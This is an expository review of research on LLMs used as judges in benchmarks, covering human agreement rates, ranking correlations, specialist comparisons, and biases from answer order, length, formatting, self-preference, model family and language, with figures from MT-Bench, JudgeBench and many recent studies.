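| Random guessing | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

The published MT-Bench score uses single-answer grading, which did a little worse than pairwise comparison when ties counted.

GPT-4's lead over the human raters comes partly from the way the researchers calculated agreement. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement among people is one third. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people, or two thirds. A judge that usually sides with the majority will therefore score higher than the people do among themselves. Zheng and colleagues point this out and calculate the highest score any judge could reach, which is how often a single vote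 matches the majority. On the first turn, this limit was 81 percent with ties included and 90 percent without them. GPT-4 came close to the limit without ties but was 15 points below it when ties were included.

### Why ties matter

The figures without ties leave out every comparison in which either GPT-4 or the person declared a tie, which on the first turn means 484 of 1,343. Judging from the published percentages, GPT-4 and the raters agreed on only about a third of those. Some of GPT-4's ties were comparisons in which its verdict changed with the order of the answers, so the 85 percent figure leaves out much of the judge's inconsistency.

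This makes weak judges look better than they are. The researchers also compared three judges with about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena's visitors.

| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Share of comparisons left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 48% |

Without ties, the three judges seem almost equally good, but Claude-v1's figure covers less than half of the comparisons.

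Counting ties also has a drawback, because a case where the judge declares a tie and the person slightly prefers one answer counts as the same disagreement as a complete reversal. Reporting agreement both with and without ties avoids the problem. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support by chat models, reports both for pairs of LLM judges. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same verdict in 66 percent of all comparisons and in 82 percent of those where neither declared a tie.

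### Agreement falls when models are close

The 85 percent figure is an average over very different pairs of models. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement, excluding ties, ranged from 70 percent for the most similar pairs to nearly 100 percent for the most unequal ones. LLaMA-13B won no more than about 15 percent of its comparisons in any category, so almost any judge could tell its answers were worse. Adding more models like it to the study would have raised the average agreement without improving the judge.

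People probably also disagree with each other more about close pairs, which would explain part of the drop to 70 percent. But close pairs matter to leaderboard readers, who often want to know which of two leading models is better, and to developers, who want to know whether this week's version beats last week's. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) criticise other researchers for testing judges under conditions that differ from how developers use them, and test judges on models that are closer in capability.

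Agreement is also lower in a newer test with stronger models. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes cast in 2025, covering nine models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. The median agreement was 0.22 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. This somewhat understates agreement, because the researchers excluded tied votes but let the judges declare ties, so every tie counted as a disagreement. If voters chose the left and right answers equally often, the published figures imply that, among verdicts that weren't ties, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched the voter about 70 percent of the time, and the worst, GPT-6 Luna, about 54 percent.

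Han and Kim also cite a test by the team behind Chatbot Arena, in which twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6 percent of the time. The earlier sample, from 2023, included weak models such as LLaMA-13B and Dolly-12B, which made many of the choices easy, so the newer result doesn't show that judges have become worse.

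### Good judging or persuasion?

When a rater in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said it was in 75 percent of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's judgments may help people make better ones.

Raters may be right to change their votes after reading GPT-4's explanation, for example if it points out an arithmetic error they missed. But they would also change their votes if GPT-4 were simply good at writing convincing explanations. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. MT-Bench's raters voted before they saw GPT-4's view, which protects their original votes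 from this effect but not their answers to the follow-up question.

The follow-up had no control group. To separate good judging from persuasion, the researchers could have asked GPT-4 to defend the answer it had rejected and shown that defence to other raters. If about a third of those raters had also changed their votes, GPT-4's explanations would be persuasive whichever answer it defended.

Finding a verdict reasonable is also weaker than agreeing with it, because a rater can accept either verdict when two answers are almost equally good. In at least 41 percent of the cases, raters found GPT-4's judgment reasonable but kept their own vote.

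### Agreement on answers and agreement on rankings

A leaderboard reader may not care about single verdicts if the final ranking is right. A judge can disagree with people often about which answer is better and still rank the models as they do, because its errors may cancel out. A judge can also agree with people on most prompts and still rank the models differently. Suppose people and a judge compare models A and B on 100 prompts. People prefer A on 52 and B on 48. The judge agrees with them on all but five prompts, where people prefer A and it prefers B. It then ranks B first, 53 to 47, despite agreeing with people on 95 prompts.

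| The judge's disagreements | People prefer A | Judge prefers A | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 favour A, 20 favour B | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| All 5 favour B | 52 | 47 | 95 |

In the first row, the judge agrees with people on only 60 prompts but gives A exactly the right win rate. In the second, it agrees on 95 prompts but picks the wrong overall winner.

The first row also shows why a correct ranking is little evidence of a model's particular strengths. A judge that picked A on a random 70 percent of prompts would agree with people on 58 of 100 on average, almost as many as the judge in the example. So a judge can be right about which model wins overall even if its picks on individual prompts are little better than random.

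Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested how well judges rank models. They had 48 judges score the answers of 63 models to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto. Ten language models, each prompted in four ways, made up 40 of the judges, and the other eight were reward models, which are trained to score answers. They then compared each judge's ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena's votes on hard English prompts. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good", reached a Kendall's τ of 0.83, which means it ordered about one pair of models in twelve differently from the Arena votes. Judges that did better on a test of single verdicts did not always produce better rankings.

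The judges could also rank two models correctly but misjudge the gap between them. When people preferred the stronger model of a pair about 80 percent of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90 percent of the time. Users may therefore find a smaller difference between two models than a large lead in judged win rate suggests.

Dubois and colleagues report an even higher correlation, 0.98, between AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates and Chatbot Arena. But high correlations are easier to reach when models differ widely in strength. Han and Kim found that the ranking of nine strong models depended heavily on the judge. Before collecting the verdicts, they predicted a median τ above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

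| Judge | Agreement on single answers (κ) | Agreement on ranking (τ) | Pairs with no reliable match (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 |

Voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of models. The last column counts how many of these pairs had a favourite that even 100 verdicts did not reliably identify. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each failed on one pair but needed only 25 verdicts for the other 22, while human votes needed 50 or more for eight pairs. A judge that shares voters' preferences can thus be less noisy than the voters. If a judge's preferences differ from theirs, more verdicts only make the wrong result more certain. For example, voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models,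 but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth.

These figures do not show that small models are generally better judges. The ranking covers only nine models, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.67 comes from just four of the 36 possible pairs. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

In *NormasTCU* (2026), a test of search systems with documents in Brazilian Portuguese, DeepSeek-3.2 made the smallest errors when grading single documents, but GPT-5-mini and Sabiazinho-4 better preserved the human ranking of the systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports a one-sided error large enough to reverse a ranking, with LLM judges placing every search system that used a language model above a group of reference systems that human assessors had ranked higher.

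### Questions with a right answer

Human votes are a poor standard when the question is too hard for the voters. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore tested judges on pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. They had GPT-4o answer difficult exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems several times. They kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because both answers came from the same model, the judge could not rely on differences in style between models. The final set had 350 pairs, with 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

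Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got credit if it chose the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. With Arena-Hard-Auto's judging prompt, GPT-4o was right on 56.6 percent of pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 64.3 percent and o3-mini, a reasoning model, on 80.9 percent. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9 percent. Tan and colleagues' comparison of that score with random guessing is too harsh, because a judge that tossed a coin for each order would choose the correct answer both times on only 25 percent of pairs.

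The test was also unusually hard for GPT-4o, since the researchers chose questions on which it was unreliable. When they built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3 to 44.8 percent. A model's accuracy as a judge was generally close to its accuracy at solving the problems. GPT-4o, for example, judged 56.6 percent of the pairs correctly and solved 54.6 percent of the problems. A benchmark with an LLM judge is therefore least reliable on problems the judge can't solve, which may include those where a new model has improved most.

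Newer judges now do well on JudgeBench, but they don't predict people's preferences as well. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports results for both JudgeBench and Arena-Expert, which is based on votes on Chatbot Arena's expert-level prompts.

| Judge | JudgeBench | Arena-Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 90.9% | 63.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% | 61.9% |

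Kimi-K3 is the best of these judges at finding the correct answer but the worst at predicting votes, so benchmark builders may have to decide which of the two they want a judge to do.

JudgeBench takes its correct answers from existing tests, so it can't cover questions that lack a short, checkable answer. The datasets for *No Free Labels*, a study of the limits of judges without human guidance, contain human verdicts on whether longer answers, such as a comparison of three accounting methods, are correct.

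### Comparisons with specialists

Specialists can check details that most visitors to Chatbot Arena would miss, but their agreement with LLM judges varies greatly by field.

Medicine is one of the fields where LLM judges agree less with people. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical specialists and LLM judges compared answers to questions that had come up in patient care. The two groups generally agreed on the best model but not on the order of the others. The judges' average correlation with the specialists' ratings was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. For a panel combining several judges, the correlation was −0.067. The judges also reported larger gaps between the models than the specialists did. In advertising, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that rank correlations between LLM judges and human panels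 were typically 0.35 or lower, and that changing the judge often changed the order of the models.

The results in law are better but uneven. For *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, three people graded each solution without knowing who had written it. Their average grade correlated with the judge's at 0.76 for 30 solutions by humans and 0.64 for 15 by language models. The samples are too small to establish a difference, but 0.64 is the relevant figure for a benchmark of language models. Changing the judge made the grades stricter or more lenient but didn't change the order of the systems. However, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that an LLM's grades on a Polish qualifying exam for members of a national appeals body differed substantially from the human examiners'.

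Specialists sometimes disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The LLM judge agreed with a single expert 68 percent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58 percent of the time. As with MT-Bench, this is partly because the judge tended to side with the majority, which it did on eight of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the judge's agreement rate runs from 54 to 80 percent, so the difference may be due to chance.

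### Agreement does not mean that both are right

All of these comparisons use human votes as the standard, but people share some of the judges' biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and LLM judges. If a made-up citation sways both a voter and a judge, their matching verdicts count as a success in an agreement study. Training a judge on human ratings does not solve the problem, because the judge also learns the raters' biases and inconsistencies, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out.

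Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. In 2,351 comparisons where three judges from different companies all gave a clear verdict, Han and Kim found that all three disagreed with the voter 15.8 percent of the time, compared with the 3.5 percent expected if their errors were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have picked the worse answer, and with one vote per comparison the researchers could not tell which. They think careless or unusual votes explain a good part of the disagreement, because there was only one pair of models for which all three judges were wrong about which model voters preferred overall.

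Some questions have no single right verdict. One reader may want a short answer about inflation while another wants a detailed one. The usual way to choose a judge is to combine people's verdicts into one correct label per question, then pick the judge that matches those labels most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) shows that this can lead testers to pick a judge that performs up to 34 percent worse than one chosen by methods that allow for disagreement.

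## Controlled experiments on the judge: order, length, authorship and language

When a judge and a voter disagree, an agreement study cannot show which of them was wrong. Controlled experiments can reveal a judge's errors without comparing its verdicts to human votes. The researcher changes only something that should not matter, such as which answer comes first. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong.

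### The order of the two answers

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-3.5 wrote two answers to each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions. Three judges compared each pair, then compared it again with the two answers in the opposite order.

| Judge (2023) | Same verdict both times | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
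| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The remaining comparisons ended in errors. Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2 percent when the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, which suggests that its inconsistency came partly from favouring whichever answer was labelled "Assistant A".

This was a hard test because both answers came from the same model, and even people sometimes could not tell which was better. GPT-4 was more consistent when the answers came from different models. It was consistent on 67.5 percent of pairs from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, and on 98.8 percent of pairs from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

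GPT-4's consistency also varied by task. It was 86 percent on mathematics and coding, but only 44 percent on science questions, 42 percent on writing and 36 percent on the humanities. This unevenness can distort comparisons of a model's scores across subjects. Suppose a judge prefers a model's answers 70 percent of the time when it judges by content, and otherwise follows the order of the answers, which splits those verdicts evenly. If 14 percent of the mathematics verdicts follow the order, the model's win rate there is 0.86 × 70 + 0.14 × 50 = 67.2 percent. If 64 percent of the humanities verdicts do, its win rate there is 0.36 × 70 + 0.64 × 50 = 57.2 percent. The model would look ten points weaker in the humanities although its real lead is the same. The distortion should be smaller on a benchmark, because most answers differ more than these pairs did. Consistent verdicts are also not necessarily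 accurate. Zheng and colleagues note that judges were more confident on mathematics and coding, but often wrong.

MT-Bench has the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and counts disagreements as ties, so a judge that always picks the first answer gives both models half a point. AlpacaEval compares each pair once, in random order. This needs half as many judgments, and order bias cancels out on average over many prompts, but each verdict stays noisy. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three examples of good judgments to the judge's prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0 to 77.5 percent, but its agreement with people hardly changed, and GPT-3.5 switched from favouring the first answer to favouring the second.

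Counting disagreements as ties removes the advantage of going first, but it also discards information. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used judges from four families of open models and found that the winner changed after the swap in 55.4 percent of pairs. More than half of the comparisons therefore became ties, including any in which the judge had a slight but real preference.

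A reversal rate above 50 percent also suggests that the judge is not just guessing. If a judge has a stable preference and picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. If a judge instead ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q, its verdicts conflict whenever it picks the same position twice, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma 2's reversal rate of 78.8 percent fits a judge that ignores content and picks the first answer 88 percent of the time.

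Answer order affects stronger judges much less. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench answers and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50 percent. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Among the 16 judges with repeated runs, swapping the answers changed the median judge's verdict in 9 percent of cases on MT-Bench and 17 percent on JudgeBench, the set of paired right and wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so these models might do better or worse in normal use.

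Repeating the test in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992, because it kept making the same position-driven choices.

The 9 percent is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 35 percent in 2023, because the newer MT-Bench test used answers from different models. Order effects are still common when the choice is a matter of taste. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people and judges rate chatbot answers that contain advertisements, reports an average swap error rate of 31.4 percent across eight judges, and 24.4 percent for the best one.

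A judge's bias also varies with the kind of text. Four of the recent studies include GPT-4o-mini: Norman and colleagues' work; *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026); *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small test of two judges; and *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries.

| Material | Result for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench answers | 12.7% of verdicts changed after a swap |
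| JudgeBench answers | 38.0% changed |
| Long texts in the WP-Bench set | 78.7% contradicted each other |
| 29 questions in the two-judge test | first answer favoured on 72% of questions |
| Summaries | second answer favoured in 91% of clearly order-driven cases |

The same model can favour the first answer in one setting and the second in another. In Brocai and Becker's study, when GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts depended on order, it chose the first text 97 percent of the time for reading passages but 3 percent of the time for student essays. A tester therefore cannot use a single measurement of a judge's position bias to correct its scores in every setting.

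Grading one answer at a time does not rule out order effects, because the grading prompt may itself contain a list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judges that grade with a rubric and compared one fixed order with a balanced mix of orders. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, the top-ranked answer changed in 21 to 38 percent of cases. Shuffling the order at random improved correlation with human ratings about as much as using all the permutations.

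### Length and formatting

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges prefer longer answers, using 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased items before the originals, so a list of five points became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3 percent), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7 percent). All three declared a tie when given two identical answers.

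A judge that detects outright repetition may still reward subtler padding. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used 50 pairs of answers in which the second was about 2.8 times as long as the first but added no new facts, so the right verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1. Another set of pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold type and bullet points.

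Norman and colleagues tested the same five judges, among others, but used ordinary MT-Bench answers and calculated how strongly the verdict correlated with the difference in length.

| Judge | Bias toward padded answers | Correlation of length and verdict | Bias toward markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 | +0.72 |
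| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 | +0.68 |

The correlations suggest that length bias has almost disappeared, since the largest value among all 21 judges was 0.010, but three of the five judges in Soumik's test clearly prefer padding. Soumik's test is better evidence about length itself, because length and quality vary together in ordinary answers and a correlation cannot separate them. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, so the two Gemini judges may have liked its style. That would not explain Llama's score, which was the highest.

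Only Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward concise answers, but −0.12 means a difference of just six pairs in 50, which could be chance unless most of its other verdicts were ties. The judges did take content into account. In 25 further pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40 percent of its length, and all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88 percent of the time.

A judge may even reward length when the answer is irrelevant. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers kept their high scores after the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

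Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five judges. A preference for markdown would be reasonable if readers found it much clearer, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53 percent of the time, close to the human rate. Two raters are too few for a precise figure, but the gap between them and most of the judges is wide.

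Soumik found no judging procedure that reduced the length bias of every judge. Testers can strip the formatting from all answers before judging, but length is harder to equalise without changing the content. AlpacaEval therefore uses a regression to correct for length after judging.

### A judge's own answers and those of its relatives

Whether a judge favours its own answers is harder to test, because if GPT-4 prefers its own answers, they may be better. A researcher can reverse the order of two answers without changing their text, but cannot easily change who wrote an answer without also changing its quality.

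In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own answers by comparing the judges' verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 percent higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded they had too little data to say whether the judges favoured their own answers.

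In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. This suggested that a judge recognises its own writing and rewards it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, proposed a simpler explanation for much of the evidence. Researchers usually look for self-preference in cases where the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's. These tend to be hard questions for the judge, so it may pick the worse answer because it is unsure, regardless of who wrote that answer.

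The control replaces the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference. On AlpacaEval questions, Gemma-2-9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5 percent chance of being better than the rival's. It gave other models' inferior answers a 20.6 percent chance, so its self-preference was 22.9 points. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own inferior answers 49.8 percent and other models' 50.0 percent, so it was guessing and had no self-preference.

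Across 37,448 comparisons from repeats of four earlier studies, the control removed 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference. On the news summaries, the effect reversed. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a probability of 47 to 49 percent, compared with about 67 to 70 percent for other models' inferior summaries. Some larger models still clearly favored their own answers, including Qwen2.5-72B, which showed a 19.3-point preference on multiple-choice questions. The control is imperfect because two answers can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. It also relied on other language models to decide which answers to open-ended questions were inferior.

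Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence requirements for a story, then graded one another's selections from 1 to 7. No model wrote any prose, but a simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance.

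When the judges were not told which model had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average grade than the others'. Most of that gap came from real differences in quality. Kimi K2.6 graded its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others', but nearly every other judge also graded them highly. After the researchers controlled for quality and for how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same grades, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

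They then added labels, some true and some false. Each selection appeared once as the judge's "own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

| Who really made the selection | Grade when labelled as the judge's own | Grade when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges gave higher grades to selections labelled as their own. The label changed the grade by about 0.4 points, and the real author made no difference. Common benchmarks avoid this effect because they do not tell the judge which model wrote each answer. But the effect could return if a tester leaves a model's name in the prompt or an answer begins by naming its maker.

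A larger and more recent medical study points the other way. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. Uncertainty alone cannot explain this, because a judge that ranked at random would place its own answer in the middle on average, which would help models with weak answers and hurt those with strong ones. In conversations with simulated patients, the effect was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

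These judges need not have recognised their own work. A model that thinks a thorough list of treatments is good medicine will write such lists and also rank them highly. Wataoka and colleagues, whose study both Ansari and Chae cite, found that judges favour text they find easy to predict, which a model's own text usually is. Whatever the cause, the judge's own model gains on the benchmark. Showing the models' names reduced the judges' preference for their own work slightly, by 0.09 places, while the labels in Chae and colleagues' experiment had a strong effect. However, a judge that reads "your own selection" knows whose it is, while a judge that reads a list of model names may not know which is its own.

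A judge can also favour related models. Awuni and colleagues tested this with 194 prompts, most of them from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and made sure that no judge saw its own answers. A single judge's preferences reflect the quality of the answers as well as any bias. The Qwen judge appeared to favour Qwen by 16.0 percentage points and the Yi judge appeared not to favour Yi, but Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were weak, so any judge would have preferred Qwen's. A fair comparison therefore measures how much more support one family's answers get from the related judge than from the other three judges.

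| Family of the answers | Support from the related judge | Average support from the three others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding.) The average advantage was 6.7 points, and it remained when the researchers controlled for length, general quality and the verdicts of two human raters. Text from related models was also about twice as predictable per token to the judges, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61 percent. This association does not prove that predictability causes the preference. Among pairs whose winner stayed the same after a swap, the advantage was 21.1 points. The researchers do not offer this as a better estimate, because stable pairs are a selected group, but it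 illustrates how counting reversals as ties can hide a second bias.

Using judges from several model families helps reduce favouritism. In Koyama, Wada and colleagues' *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of image captions, all 12 models favoured their own captions, and LLaVA-1.5 also favoured those of other LLaVA models. Combining several judges reduced these preferences without making the grades less accurate. But the panel has to be balanced. In Awuni and colleagues' test, 18.5 percent of outcomes changed when a panel included a relative of one of the two competing models.

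In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judges every answer against one of its own. If it favours its own answers, all other models get lower win rates. Their ranking would stay the same if the drop were equal for every model, but it may be smaller for models that write like GPT-4 Turbo.

### Answers in different languages

The main benchmarks are largely in English, and a judge that works well in English may not work well in other languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on MMLU questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. The judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer. The researchers ran each test with the answers in both orders and averaged the results, except for one test with GPT-5.1, where money was short.

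When both answers were in the same language, judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some were close to chance. The gaps were smallest in subjects such as mathematics and engineering and largest in the humanities and social sciences. So a judge that seems equally good in English and Swahili on mathematics may still be unreliable on psychology or business. The judge may be less capable in Swahili, so these gaps are not necessarily due to bias against the language.

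The clearer evidence of bias comes from pairs in which one answer was in English and the other was not. Zhou and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy when the English answer was right and subtracted its accuracy when the other answer was right. A judge that assessed only content would score zero. With English questions, most judges favoured the English answer. Results varied when the question was in the other language. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always leaned toward English, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always leaned toward the language of the question. Some judges may therefore reward a chat model for answering a Hindi question in English, even though this would annoy the user.

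Predictability explains only part of this. For M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between a text's unpredictability and the judge's preference for it was about −0.3 to −0.4, so the judge somewhat preferred predictable text. But it still favoured English over Chinese when both answers were equally predictable. The researchers did not test a remedy. Swapping the order of the answers does not help, because it does not change their languages. Arena-Hard-Auto left out non-English prompts, which protects its ranking from this bias but means that the ranking does not measure how well a model writes in other languages.

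### Wrong solutions that mislead the judge

A judge can misgrade answers to a problem that it can solve. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced reference-guided grading, in which GPT-4 saw its own separately written solution. Its failures on 20 math cases fell from 14 with the normal prompt to 3. They also tried a simpler method, a single prompt telling GPT-4 to solve the problem and then grade. It failed 6 times and often copied the mistake from the answers it was about to grade. Both methods did much better than the normal prompt, but with only 20 cases, the difference between 6 and 3 failures could be chance.

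Newer judges rarely choose the wrong answer on JudgeBench. When Norman and colleagues had models judge each pair once, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 96.4 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6 percent. GPT-4o, at 66.7 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B, at 66.4 percent, were much closer to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers did not check whether the judges could solve the problems they got wrong, so the results do not show how many errors came from a misleading answer and how many from an inability to solve the problem. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that still uses a judge from 2024 is prone to these errors.

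### Remedies side by side

Soumik compared several remedies on the same two sets of items. One was 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human verdicts, and the other was about 200 comparisons from LLMBar, a test in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the correct label. "Reasoning" means that the judge had to analyse the answers step by step before deciding. "Combined" means reasoning with a list of criteria, with the answers shown in both orders.

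| Judge and test | Plain prompt | Both orders | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, MT-Bench | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MT-Bench | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MT-Bench | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MT-Bench | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, LLMBar | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
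| Gemini 2.5 Flash, LLMBar | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LLMBar | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LLMBar | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o, LLMBar | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |

The combined method helped three judges on MT-Bench and made no difference to the other two. Judging in both orders lowered every judge's result on LLMBar, partly because one answer in each LLMBar pair is always better, so every tie counts as an error. On a leaderboard, the better model loses only half a point for a tie, and it would sometimes have lost the whole point if the judge had seen the answers in only one order.

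The combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, the largest MT-Bench gain in the table, but it also raised the model's bias toward markdown from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone reduced that bias to 0.49, and reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, which is still a strong preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in several Qwen models.

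### From the laboratory to the leaderboard

Researchers deliberately make the two answers in these experiments equally good, so that differences in quality don't affect the judge's choice. The figures therefore don't measure how many points a bias adds to a leaderboard score. A judge that prefers markdown when the content is identical may still choose a correct answer in plain prose over a wrong one with bullet points.

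How much a bias changes the ranking depends on which verdicts it affects. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60 percent of comparisons. Some spread their errors evenly across all pairs, and others made more errors on pairs with a wide gap in quality. The ranking got worse as more of the errors fell on those pairs. A judge that favors longer answers only when two answers are nearly equal in quality therefore does less harm than one that favors them even when they are clearly worse. Testing only pairs of equal quality cannot distinguish these two kinds of judge.

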